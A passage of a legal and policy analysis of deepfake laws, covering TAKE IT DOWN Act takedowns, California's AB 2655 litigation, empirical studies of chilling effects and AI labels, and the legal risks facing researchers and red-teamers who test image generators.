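The agency has also asked for more than the Act requires. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance and suggests giving each request a number and sending victims status updates. The law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* describes such steps as additional suggestions. These steps would help victims with little harm to speech. Suggesting that platforms also notify uploaders would have protected speakers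 too.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* found that Reddit used the same reporting process for "fake" pornography and real intimate images, while Instagram put a small note at the bottom of a screen with a link to a form outside the app. Meta told Indicator that it had already been complying for several months.

No public figures show how many pictures platforms have removed under the Act or how many of those were lawful. The Act does not require platforms to publish these numbers, though Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published on the day of the deadline, urged them to do so voluntarily. The FTC's May announcement does not estimate the likely volume. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) again invited complaints from people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours, but did not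 report how many people had already complained.

Even a full count of complaints to the FTC would leave out wrongful removals. The agency's website takes reports of platforms that failed to remove a picture or set up a removal process, but it has no equivalent for people whose lawful pictures were removed.

### Speed as the remedy

Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned Congress before the vote that people would use the removal process against lawful posts they disliked. President Donald Trump gave them an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Critics also distrusted the FTC, which would enforce the law, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners that month. An agency under political control could pursue hostile platforms over doubtful pictures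 and leave friendly platforms alone. Vagueness doctrine is meant to prevent such arbitrary enforcement.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of intimate image abuse, welcomed the criminal provisions but called the removal provisions highly susceptible to misuse and likely to be counterproductive for victims. One of its concerns was that false requests take up time moderators need to find the real ones.

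Other victims' advocates reply that a slow remedy is almost useless, because strangers can copy a picture within hours and a court order months later cannot recall the copies. RAINN's *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) presents the deadline and the complaint site together as a way to hold platforms accountable.

The best evidence for the advocates' position is an audit of X reported in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026). Researchers, including some at the University of Michigan, posted 50 AI-generated nudes and reported half under copyright law and half under X's own policy. X removed all 25 in the copyright group within 25 hours and none of the others in more than three weeks. The sample is small and covers one platform before the Act's deadline, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. It suggests that a legal duty makes a platform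 act when a voluntary policy does not. The audit did not test whether X would also have removed lawful pictures on request.

Advocates have good reason to resist a counter-notice like the one in copyright law. A platform that receives one restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the person who complained goes to court. A man who posted a fake nude could fill in a form and force the woman it depicts to sue, probably under her own name, to keep it offline. This argument is much weaker against notifying uploaders or letting them ask for a second human review while the picture stays down.

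### Mistaken takedowns under copyright law

Copyright law offers the closest comparison for which there is data. Since 1998, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has protected online services from damages if, among other things, they promptly remove material that a copyright owner reports. Researchers have studied this system by examining removal requests and by sending false ones.

Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter's *Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (2006) examined 876 takedown notices, most of them sent to Google. About 30% raised an obvious question for a court, such as whether the use was fair. The largest study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) by Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million, most of which asked Google to remove search results. In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material plainly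 did not match the work the sender claimed to own. That rate would mean about 4.5 million such requests in the whole set. Another 28.4% of the sampled requests had features that raised clear questions about their validity.

The 4.2% are plain mistakes, but the 28.4% include requests that identified the work poorly or faced a possible fair use defence. Many of those may have been justified, so the sum of the two figures is not an error rate. Both figures also count requests rather than removals, and Google rejects some requests.

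In 2004 Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested how internet providers respond to false copyright complaints. She put an 1871 text by Multatuli, long out of copyright, on the servers of ten providers, then complained to each on behalf of an invented rights holder. Seven removed it. Ten providers are too few to give a reliable rate, but the text was old enough that a minute's research would have shown the claim was false.

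Counter-notices did little to correct such mistakes. The online services interviewed for the 2016 study reported receiving very few, partly because users feared being sued. YouTube's simpler system for disputing automated copyright claims gets more use. In the first half of 2021, users disputed fewer than 1% of about 722 million claims and won about 60% of those disputes, or 2.2 million. People who dispute a claim are more likely than others to have a good case, so the 60% rate cannot be applied to undisputed claims.

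The Take It Down Act most resembles copyright law in its incentives. Both rely on a private complaint, ask a company to act before any court does, and make removal the safer choice. The Take It Down Act creates more pressure in two ways. It sets a deadline in hours, which copyright law does not, and a service that ignores a request violates the Act itself. Ignoring a copyright notice only removes a defence, so the service is liable only if the material infringes.

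In other respects, copyright probably overstates the likely errors. Companies send copyright requests in bulk with software that matches titles and file names, whereas a request about an intimate picture normally comes from the person shown. A moderator can also tell more easily whether a picture contains nudity than whether a clip is fair use. Most people would accept more mistaken deletions to stop a fake nude from spreading than to stop a pirated song. The copyright studies are good evidence that some requests will be false and that some platforms will not check, but they cannot be used to predict how often either will happen.

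### How California's AB 2655 fell

California imposed a removal duty on political content, where definitions are harder to apply than a list of body parts. AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in the state to let Californians report "materially deceptive content" about candidates and officials. Platforms had to answer reports within 36 hours and, within 72 hours, remove or label whatever met the definition. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could sue a platform that refused, but only for a court order.

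The definition was nearly identical to the one in AB 2839, which exposed individual speakers to lawsuits. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) applies the definition to real posts. One was a 2024 clip of JD Vance telling an audience that Democrats call Republicans anti-union and "sometimes the shoe fits". It stopped just before he exempted himself and Donald Trump. The words are his, so the clip arguably shows only what he said, but the cut reverses his point. Another post, by Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, showed AI pictures of Trump being arrested. The law exempted satire and parody without defining either.

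X says it carries about 170 billion posts a year and received 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, or more than 1.2 million a day. Those reports indicate the scale of moderation, but they covered all kinds of content worldwide, not just election deepfakes. X also argues that the law covered at least 866 candidates in 2026. The judge accepted that number, but X's list reaches it only by including 539 county and city clerks, who run elections and are not candidates in them. The legislature's analysts made a stronger version of this argument in April 2024, when they warned that a platform would have to know whether a write-in candidate for a small local office had really said something.

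X's strongest argument is that the law let people sue a platform for refusing to remove a post but not for wrongly removing one. X gives less weight to the mental state requirement. A platform had to remove a post only if it knew that the post met the conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact, so an honest mistake about an obscure candidate would probably have been defensible, though the platform might still have had to defend it in court.

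X and the video platform Rumble challenged AB 2655 alongside Christopher Kohls and the Babylon Bee. On 5 August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled for the two platforms under Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. He reasoned that deciding whether to remove a post is what publishers do and that adding a label is similar to editing. Because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, he invalidated the whole statute. Mendez also accepted that platforms would censor too much to avoid liability, but he inferred this from the law's incentives, without removal data.

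The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) expressly leaves undecided whether the law violated the First Amendment or was vague, and it bars the state from enforcing the law against only two platforms, X and Rumble. Kohls and the other creators then signed an agreement in which the state promised not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 protects. The practical result is broad, but the ruling is not a precedent against unclear definitions of deepfakes, and a state could not save a similar law by defining them more clearly.

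California has appealed, arguing that the law does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice, only a duty to obey a statute. X answers that someone still has to judge whether each post fits the definition, and that every law imposes a duty to obey it. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the platforms and creators have asked the Ninth Circuit to keep the law blocked.

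Section 230 is a much weaker defence against the Take It Down Act than against state laws. Its clause overriding state laws does not apply to an act of Congress, and courts generally let a later, specific statute prevail over an earlier, general one. However, Congress did not explicitly exempt the Act from Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit has used Section 230 to block some claims under federal child pornography laws. To try this defence, a platform would have to leave a doubtful picture online and risk an FTC penalty.

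## What measurements of chilling effects show

A speaker deciding whether to post a doubtful clip makes much the same calculation as a platform deciding whether to keep it. In a simple model, the speaker publishes if

*B* > *rF* + *A*,

where *B* is the benefit of publishing, *r* the speaker's own estimate of the chance of liability, *F* the penalty and *A* the cost of legal advice. The estimate *r* equals *d* × *e*. Here *d* is the doubt about coverage, meaning how likely the speaker thinks it is that the law covers the clip, and *e* is the chance that someone successfully enforces the law against a clip it does cover. The model leaves out the cost of defending a lawsuit, which the earlier formula included, so it understates the deterrent.

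Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illustrator can sell a satirical AI clip about a mayor for $300. The clip is lawful, but the definition is unclear, and she sees a 20% chance that it covers her work. She also expects one covered clip in ten to lead to a $20,000 penalty. Her expected penalty is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 × $20,000 = $400. A lawyer could settle the question for $500. She expects to lose money either way, so she drops the clip. She would sell it if the law clearly permitted it.

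| Situation (invented figures) | Benefit | Doubt about coverage | Penalty | Expected penalty | Publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law clearly permits the clip | $300 | 0% | $20,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Unclear law | $300 | 20% | $20,000 | $400 | No |
| Unclear law, smaller penalty | $300 | 20% | $5,000 | $100 | Yes |
| Unclear law, better-paid speaker | $3,000 | 20% | $20,000 | $400 | Yes |
| Nearly clear law, huge penalty | $300 | 2% | $200,000 | $400 | No |

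Without a lawyer, she publishes only if her doubt is below *B*/(*eF*), which is 15% with a $20,000 penalty and 1.5% with a $200,000 one. When the penalty is high, even a small doubt is enough to stop her. Speakers who earn little from their work are the easiest to silence, even if their audiences value it highly, because *B* does not include the audience's enjoyment.

In this model, the vague wording that deters the illustrator encourages someone planning a fake that the law is meant to stop. Under a clear ban, *d* is 100% and the expected penalty is $2,000. If vague wording lowers *d* to 60%, the expected penalty falls to $1,200, so a person who stands to gain $1,500 goes ahead.

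### Experiments with unclear rules

In the model, doubt about the law and doubt about enforcement are interchangeable, because only the product of the two probabilities matters. Feldman and Teichman (2009) tested that assumption in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* They gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of a hypothetical scenario with the same expected sanction but different sources of uncertainty. In some versions the law was imprecise, and in others the law was clear but enforcement was imperfect. Participants were less likely to comply when the law was imprecise.

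One plausible explanation is that people facing an unclear rule can tell themselves that what they want to do is allowed. The finding counts against the idea that vague wording is especially frightening, but the experiments compared a vague rule with a clear ban that officials enforce unevenly. The illustrator's alternative is a clear rule that permits her clip, and a vague rule can deter more than that rule even if it deters less than the ban.

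The participants were also deciding on their own behalf. A company's lawyer, whose job is to avoid liability, has less reason to interpret an unclear rule leniently. Vague definitions may therefore restrain platforms and toolmakers more than they restrain individual users.

### Google searches after the Snowden leaks

Much of the best-known evidence of chilling effects concerns surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked about its monitoring of phone calls and the internet. The news reached most Americans at about the same time, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after.

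For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), Marthews and Tucker followed 282 search terms in eleven countries using Google Trends, which shows how popular a term is relative to other searches. Independent raters scored how sensitive each term was. According to Penney, whose study of Wikipedia built on this design, Marthews and Tucker found a statistically significant 5% fall in searches for certain privacy-sensitive terms. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker adds that users in America's ten largest trading partners searched less on average for terms such as "anthrax" and for personal ones such as "eating disorder".

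Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, found the result interesting but pointed out in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) that searches in the other sensitive categories had fallen by a similar amount. He concluded that either something else was responsible or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. The second explanation is possible, but if fear of the government had caused the drop, searches for the terms most likely to interest the government should have fallen the most.

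The data also ended in December 2013, so they could not show a lasting change. Some users may have switched to another search engine, where they could still get the information. A later study by Sören Preibusch, which Penney describes, looked at searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity. It found that people's behaviour changed after the leaks but the changes "faded quickly".

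### Wikipedia and terrorism

In a 2016 study, legal scholar and social scientist Jonathon Penney took the terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles on English Wikipedia. Together the articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

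Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards, or about 19%. To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, Penney fitted the equation

*Y* = *β₀* + *β₁* × time + *β₂* × intervention + *β₃* × postslope + *ε*.

*Y* is the number of views in a month, *β₀* is the starting level, and *β₁* is the monthly growth before the leaks. *β₂* is the immediate change in June 2013, *β₃* is the change in monthly growth after that month, and *ε* is the variation the equation does not explain.

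The immediate drop was about 995,000 views, more than 30% of May's total. But the article on Hamas distorted the figures, because wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 each brought it around a million views in a month, compared with a usual 72,000. Without that article, the drop was about 694,000 views, or just under 25%, and growth of 41,000 views a month turned into a decline of 26,000 a month. The growth rate did not change significantly when the article was included, so Penney's evidence that the effect lasted depends on leaving it out, although he had a good reason to do so.

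Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell 15% that June. Penney subtracted this from the 25% and attributed the remaining 10 percentage points to surveillance.

For a stricter test, he compared the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles with articles on domestic security agencies, which he expected to worry readers less. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26% and views of the security articles by 19%, though the second fall was not statistically significant. After he corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's figure to depend on the last, the falls were 25% and 7%, which widened the gap between the groups from 7 points to 18. Views of infrastructure articles fell by 2%, and views of the most popular articles did not change significantly.

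These comparisons make it likely that surveillance explains some of the drop, but how much is uncertain. News may also explain some of it, since the Hamas figures show that events strongly affect this kind of reading. Bombers attacked the Boston Marathon in April 2013. If the attack raised interest in terrorism that spring, some of the June drop was a return to normal.

In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his book *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2025) writes that the study found that NSA surveillance was chilling "tens of millions of people, maybe more". But the Wikipedia data count views rather than readers, and one reader can account for many views. By the study's equation, the articles had lost fewer than 20 million views by August 2014 compared with the earlier trend. Penney's figure requires assuming that people also avoided many other pages.

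### A survey on laws and legal threats

Penney's other main study, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), is closer to the problem of vague laws. In March 2014, he asked 1,212 American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical events. One was a vaguely worded law, with severe penalties, that made it a crime to intend to harass or intimidate someone online. Another was a personal legal notice about something they had posted, modelled on the notices copyright owners send.

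| Scenario | Less likely to speak or write on certain topics | Less likely to share their own creations | More careful about what they say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague cyberbullying law | 39% | 34% | 69% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 60% | 78% |
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 72% | 81% |

The vague law had the weakest effect of the three, and 47% of respondents said it would not affect their speech at all. This fits the model, because a law alone gives most people little reason to expect enforcement, while a letter addressed to them sharply raises its probability, *e*. Tucker and Marthews make a similar point about surveillance in their chapter *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017). Drivers may panic at the sight of a police car but care little about mass monitoring.

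A friend's legal trouble can make people nearly as cautious as their own would. When the survey described a friend posting online about receiving a legal notice, 76% of respondents said they would be more careful about what they said. Complaints like those against Dan Bartel's mailers in Montana might therefore make other satirists in the state more cautious, even though the regulator eventually sided with him.

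The survey also asked what people would do if they believed the notice was mistaken. Only 34% said they would challenge it, 36% said they would not, and 30% did not know. Of those who would not or did not know, 81% mentioned the cost. But richer respondents were no more likely than poorer ones to say they would challenge it, which suggests that people do not always know what drives their decisions.

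The vague cyberbullying law deterred women from sharing their own creations less than it deterred men, though the association was weak (−0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association). Penney suggests that the law may have made women more willing to share because it offered protection from harassment, but the figures would look the same if it had only discouraged men. A law against fake nudes could plausibly encourage women to share in the same way, since a woman who fears that a classmate will use an AI tool to make fake nudes from her pictures may stop posting any. A full account of a deepfake law's effect on speech would therefore have to count the posts it makes possible as well as those it prevents.

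The survey's most serious weakness is that respondents only predicted their own behaviour. They gave up nothing by answering "less likely", and a person who worries about a law while filling in a questionnaire may forget it by the time they want to post. Penney also recruited participants through a crowdsourcing service instead of drawing a random sample.

A more important limit for AI-content laws is that the survey described only one law, a vague one, and did not ask about a clearly worded version with the same penalties. The 39% therefore combines the effect of vague wording with the effect any severe law on online speech would have. Some respondents may also have been thinking of harassment, which the law could validly forbid.

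*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) reports that in a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN America, 28% of respondents said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities because they feared surveillance. Those answers describe past behaviour, so they are somewhat better evidence than predictions of what people would do. But writers who care about surveillance may have been more willing to answer, and the survey was not about unclear laws.

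### Do people calculate at all?

Several scholars doubt that chilling effects are well established. The legal scholar Leslie Kendrick reviewed the case law and scholarship in 2013 and called the evidence behind chilling claims "flimsy". In 2014, David Sklansky found little evidence for the common belief that surveillance makes people conform. Penney cites both, along with the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, which held that the plaintiffs' fear of surveillance was too speculative to give them standing.

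Penney thinks the newer studies settle whether chilling effects exist, but he agrees with the sceptics that the traditional explanation is flawed. As he described it to Tech Policy Press in July 2026 (*A roadmap for confronting the chilling effects of censorship*), that explanation is that people know what the law requires and consciously decide to avoid a vague one. The decision model above has the same weakness, since few people estimate the odds of a lawsuit before posting a joke, and many have never heard of the law in question. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, summarises Penney's objection as being that people do not consistently make rational choices or have the legal knowledge that the traditional theory assumes.

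Penney argues instead that chilling effects are a strong form of social conformity. People who feel threatened do what they think others would do or what they believe is expected of them, sometimes without noticing. Observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and the power of whoever is making the threat all strengthen the effect. According to Chen, Penney concludes that personal threats have the greatest effect, as they did in his survey.

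Unlike the model, the theory predicts that people will add labels or soften their wording as well as fall silent, much as the newsletter writer might label an article that EU rules exempt. It also predicts that satirists will copy one another, so a few who stop posting could influence many who have never read the law. But the theory is hard to disprove. Penney writes that conformity can also make people's speech more extreme if their group expects it, so both silence and more extreme speech could count as support.

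The two accounts probably apply to different people. Large platforms, toolmakers and publishers employ lawyers who read definitions and estimate penalties, so the model describes them fairly well. Someone with a few hundred followers is more likely to react to a deleted post, a warning or a friend's experience. A clearer definition would help that person mostly by changing what platforms remove and whom officials investigate.

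### The cost of adding a label

Many laws let speakers avoid liability by adding a label, which gives the illustrator a third option. If a label reduced her clip's value by $90, she would still earn $210, so she would add the label rather than give up the sale. Disclosure rules can therefore silence fewer people than bans do, but their cost depends on how audiences respond to labels.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Altay and Gilardi traced the AI label's effect to participants' assumption that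 AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

This penalty would be unfair to many lawful users of AI. A journalist who uses AI to tidy a headline may receive the same label as a website that generates hundreds of unchecked ones, and readers will tend to assume the headline was generated and not checked. Photographers objected to Meta's "Made with AI" label for much the same reason. A label that specified what AI had done might harm the journalist less.

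Toff and Simon, in *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* (2023), found a similar effect among American readers, who trusted news less when it was labelled as AI-generated, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or fair. Listing the sources used to generate an article removed most of the loss of trust. Publishers can do this, but satirists usually have no sources to list.

These experiments measured reactions to news, where trust matters most, and asked people what they would share rather than tracking what they shared. Viewers may care less whether AI made a joke. The larger harm to satire may come from a notice that covers the picture or gives away the punchline.

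OpenAI's survey on watermarking suggested that disclosure can also drive customers away from AI companies. This and the lower trust in labelled headlines give people and companies a commercial reason to hide lawful uses of AI, whatever they think of the legal risk.

### Evidence about AI-content laws themselves

The claim that vague AI-content laws deter a large amount of lawful speech rests mostly on analogy. The surveillance studies measured private reading and searching. It was legal to read about dirty bombs, and nobody had to interpret a definition before opening the article. These studies support the general idea that fear of the authorities changes lawful behaviour, but they cannot show how much of that fear comes from unclear wording.

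Copyright is a closer comparison. The takedown studies show that platforms sometimes delete lawful material, and Penney's survey found that most people expect to become more cautious after a notice. Neither measures how many people decide not to post a lawful picture because they are unsure whether a deepfake law covers it.

In the American lawsuits, most of the direct evidence of deterrence has come from plaintiffs, who have an interest in showing harm. Dawn O'Brien's decision not to post her images of Hawaii's governor does not show how many others held back. Christopher Kohls could not show that Minnesota's law had stopped anyone from sharing his videos, and xAI reported stricter moderation in the state without a clear baseline.

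Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing posts in a state with a new deepfake law to posts in a similar state without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satirical accounts in the first state post 200 AI clips about politicians a month before the law and 140 after it, while those in the second go from 200 to 180. The estimated effect is (140 − 200) − (180 − 200) = −40 clips a month. Subtracting the second state's decline removes the effect of changes that affected both states, such as falling interest in politics.

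Researchers would then have to check how many of the missing clips were lawful, since the law is meant to stop deceptive fakes. They would also have to account for clips posted in one state reaching viewers in another, which might lead a cautious satirist to stop posting everywhere and make the law's effect look smaller than it was. To separate the effect of vague wording from that of the law as a whole, they could compare states whose laws carry similar penalties but differ in how clearly they define deepfakes. Platforms have the posting records such a study would need, and one of them, X, is suing Minnesota over its deepfake law.

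## Legal risk for researchers and red-teamers

Researchers often make synthetic media to train software that detects it, or to show to volunteers and learn who believes it. Others do red-teaming, which means trying to make an AI tool misbehave so that its developer can fix it. Legislators usually write deepfake bans with abusers or dishonest campaigns in mind, so whether a ban covers researchers tends to depend on a word like "publish" or "intent" that legislators chose for other reasons.

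### A face-swap dataset for training detectors

Suppose a university lab wants to train a detector on 10,000 short face-swapped videos. If everyone in the videos is clothed and doing something ordinary, few of the American bans apply. The Take It Down Act covers only intimate pictures, New York's law covers only advertisements, and Minnesota's election law requires intent to hurt a candidate or influence a vote.

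The videos are probably deepfakes under EU law, so a lab that uses an AI system in its work has to disclose that they are artificial. However, Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. A face-swap program that the lab wrote for the project qualifies, but a commercial app does not, even if the lab uses it for nothing else. The difference matters little here, because the lab can comply by describing the videos as fake wherever people download or watch them.

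Researchers building a detector for fake nudes need examples of them, and stricter laws cover that material. The crime in the Take It Down Act requires publishing a digital forgery. A lab can make the videos and keep them on its own computers without publishing them, but putting them on a public website is publishing. The Act does not define "publish", so it is less clear whether sending them to one partner lab counts.

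The lab could then rely on the Act's exception for disclosures made "reasonably and in good faith" for a legitimate scientific purpose. Training a detector is plainly scientific, so the doubt is about "reasonably". Restricting access, signing a contract with each recipient and using only the faces of people who agreed to take part should be enough. An open download of forged nudes of actresses who never agreed probably would not be. The exception applies to the criminal part of the Act, and the 48-hour removal duty has no similar exception. A woman who found pictures of herself in the dataset could therefore ask the site hosting it to delete them, even if the research is legitimate, as long as the site is a covered platform.

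The exception has no effect on state or foreign law. Minnesota's nudification ban, which an appeals court has put on hold, has no exemption for research or for consenting subjects. A lab that released its program to other scientists could face a penalty under the ban for each download.

In England and Wales, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence since 29 June to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that the accused made, adapted or supplied the thing for that use. A lab that built such a program to produce training data would struggle to deny this. But it has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone using the tool without the consent of the person shown. Using consenting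 volunteers and restricting access to the server would do much to establish that defence.

Scientists also like to deposit their software in permanent archives so that others can repeat the work. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) advises researchers that they are responsible for the models they publish, and warns that they may be unable to correct or withdraw a model from a permanent archive after someone misuses it. The safest course for this lab is therefore to publish its detector and results, and to give the generator and the intimate videos only to people it has vetted. This is some loss to open science, but many ethics committees would ask for the same restrictions even without a deepfake law.

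### A fake candidate video in an experiment

Suppose political scientists want to know whether a realistic fake video of a candidate changes how people vote. Three weeks before an election, they show 500 volunteers such a video, ask how they plan to vote, and then explain that the video was fake.

Minnesota's election deepfake law has no exemption for research, so scientists who show volunteers a deepfake of a candidate must rely on its intent requirement. They know that the video is a deepfake, and the candidate has not agreed to it. But they want to measure its influence, not to change the election result, and they tell the volunteers the truth within the hour. A prosecutor would struggle to prove the necessary intent, so the requirement protects these scientists better than it protects satirists.

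Hawaii's Act 191, which a judge has barred state officials from enforcing, would have been much harder on the researchers. It covered people who recklessly disregarded the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters", which is the risk the experiment is designed to measure. If the video moved 2% of the volunteers, it would change ten votes, and the explanation afterwards might not reverse all of them. Clark and Lewandowsky found that warnings reduce a fake's influence without eliminating it. Scientists who had read that study could hardly claim not to know of the risk, while a less careful experimenter who had read nothing might have a better defence. The act let speakers comply by adding a disclaimer, but a notice on screen throughout would tell the volunteers what they must not know for the experiment to work.

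The EU's disclosure duty creates a similar problem. Article 50(5) of the AI Act requires that people be told no later than when they first see the deepfake, so an explanation at the end of a study comes too late. The research exemption again depends on the software. Scientists who wrote their own video generator for the study need not disclose anything under the Act, while colleagues who showed an identical video from a commercial generator would have to. Those colleagues could tell volunteers at the start that some of the videos may be fake, but it is doubtful that such a general notice is clear enough, and people who expect fakes look harder for flaws.

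Scientists can avoid election deepfake laws by waiting until after the vote or by inventing a candidate. Both choices weaken the study, because voters care less about an election that is over and know nothing about an invented politician. So these laws probably change more experiments than they prevent. The evidence is thin, however. Satirists, politicians and platforms have brought the lawsuits over these laws, not researchers, and judges have rarely had to consider how the wording applies to an experiment.

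### Testing for illegal sexual images of children

Offenders use image generators to make sexual images of children, including children they know. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of this kind in 2025. It calls this a 26,385% increase, which implies 13 the year before. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, but a developer still has good reason to test before release whether its tool can be misused this way.

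In the United States, testing whether an AI tool will generate child sexual abuse material by getting it to do so is a crime. Federal law forbids knowingly producing an obscene depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the child exists, and the minimum sentence for production is five years in prison. The law also covers attempts, so a test that the tool's safeguards blocked might also be an offence. Whether the law covers a tester depends on the word "produces". A good motive is no defence, because "knowingly" concerns what the tester knew she was making, not why. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found no federal protection for companies or researchers who run such tests.

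A tester might argue that a generated image is not obscene, because the legal definition of obscenity excludes a work that has serious scientific value when "taken as a whole". But a court would probably judge the scientific value of the picture, not of the experiment, and no sensible lawyer would advise a client to risk five years in prison on that argument. The argument would fail for a realistic picture of an identifiable child, which federal law forbids even if it is not obscene.

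Federal law also has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. The defence covers possession but not production, and its limit suits a person who finds an image by accident better than a company running automated tests. If a test generates 10,000 images that are all meant to be lawful and 0.05% turn out to be illegal, the company has five illegal images and cannot use the defence.

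The people who can legally handle this material mostly cannot test with it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that hotlines such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children are allowed to hold illegal images but not to generate them, so they cannot assess what a model can do. The police are allowed to do both but may lack the money or technical knowledge. Developers are generally allowed to do neither, so they test lawful substitutes, known as proxies, or avoid such testing entirely. They can still use digital fingerprints of known images to detect copies.

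The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (July 2026) shows that proxies had become the industry's recommended practice. The Tech Coalition, a group of technology companies that works on child protection, advises readers to use legal experts to decide which risks they can test directly and which need "lawful proxies or adjacent scenarios". It concedes that the legal limits restrict what testing can reveal. Because a lawful test can still produce an illegal image by accident, it has also created a standard form for reporting such images to the National Center, which explains that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. The form should spare the police some pointless investigations, but it is not a defence to a criminal charge.

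### Unclear limits and clear bans

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who co-wrote a July 2025 report on such images, told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. David Rust-Smith, a senior engineer at the child-protection technology nonprofit Thorn, said his organisation would do more red-teaming if it could, but does not because "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky".

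Rust-Smith's statement is among the best direct evidence that legal uncertainty deters research. He is a named source describing a decision his organisation has already made, which is stronger evidence than a survey answer about what someone might do. But it is a single remark from September 2025, and it does not identify the projects that Thorn gave up. The law has not ended all testing. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, though it did not explain how.

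A developer who wants to test directly whether a model will generate sexual images of children knows that she may not, because the federal ban on producing them is clear in every case that matters to her. Her problem is separate from vagueness, and only an exemption would solve it. Strictly speaking, the ban's effect on her is not a chilling effect, because that term refers to deterring lawful conduct. The ban is also not overbroad, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity or sexual images of real children.

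Legal uncertainty affects work related to that ban. A tester may be unsure how closely a proxy may resemble the forbidden material, or whether an accidental result counts as knowing production if she could have predicted it. Thorn's engineers already depend on authorised partners to store and review the illegal material, and must wait for feedback when a detection model performs badly. When an organisation gives up a lawful proxy test because it cannot tell where the legal boundary is, that is a chilling effect that clearer guidance could reduce without legalising anything.

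Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies in Britain "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they try to test AI models for illegal sexual images.

### Private possession and the Seventh Circuit

In August 2026 a federal appeals court recognised a right to possess some AI-made images, but the ruling does not help testers. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), a Seventh Circuit case, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, with using an image generator to produce obscene images of children, possessing and distributing them, and transferring some to a minor. The government concedes that none of the images shows a real child.

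The judges had to reconcile three Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception that lets states ban possession of sexual images of real children even at home. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) refused to extend the same reasoning to virtual images made without any child. Judge John Lee wrote that his court had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw", given what AI can now do, but that only the Supreme Court could redraw them. The panel therefore upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, while the other three charges stand.

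The ruling does not protect testers, because they must produce a new image before they can possess it, and the production charge against Anderegg survived. The right also applies only at home, whereas testers work in offices and keep their results on company servers. Showing a result to a colleague could count as distribution. The ruling covers only images that do not depict a real child, and a tester cannot guarantee in advance that a picture will not resemble one. The court also decided only how the law applies to Anderegg's alleged conduct, and its decisions bind federal trial courts in only three states.

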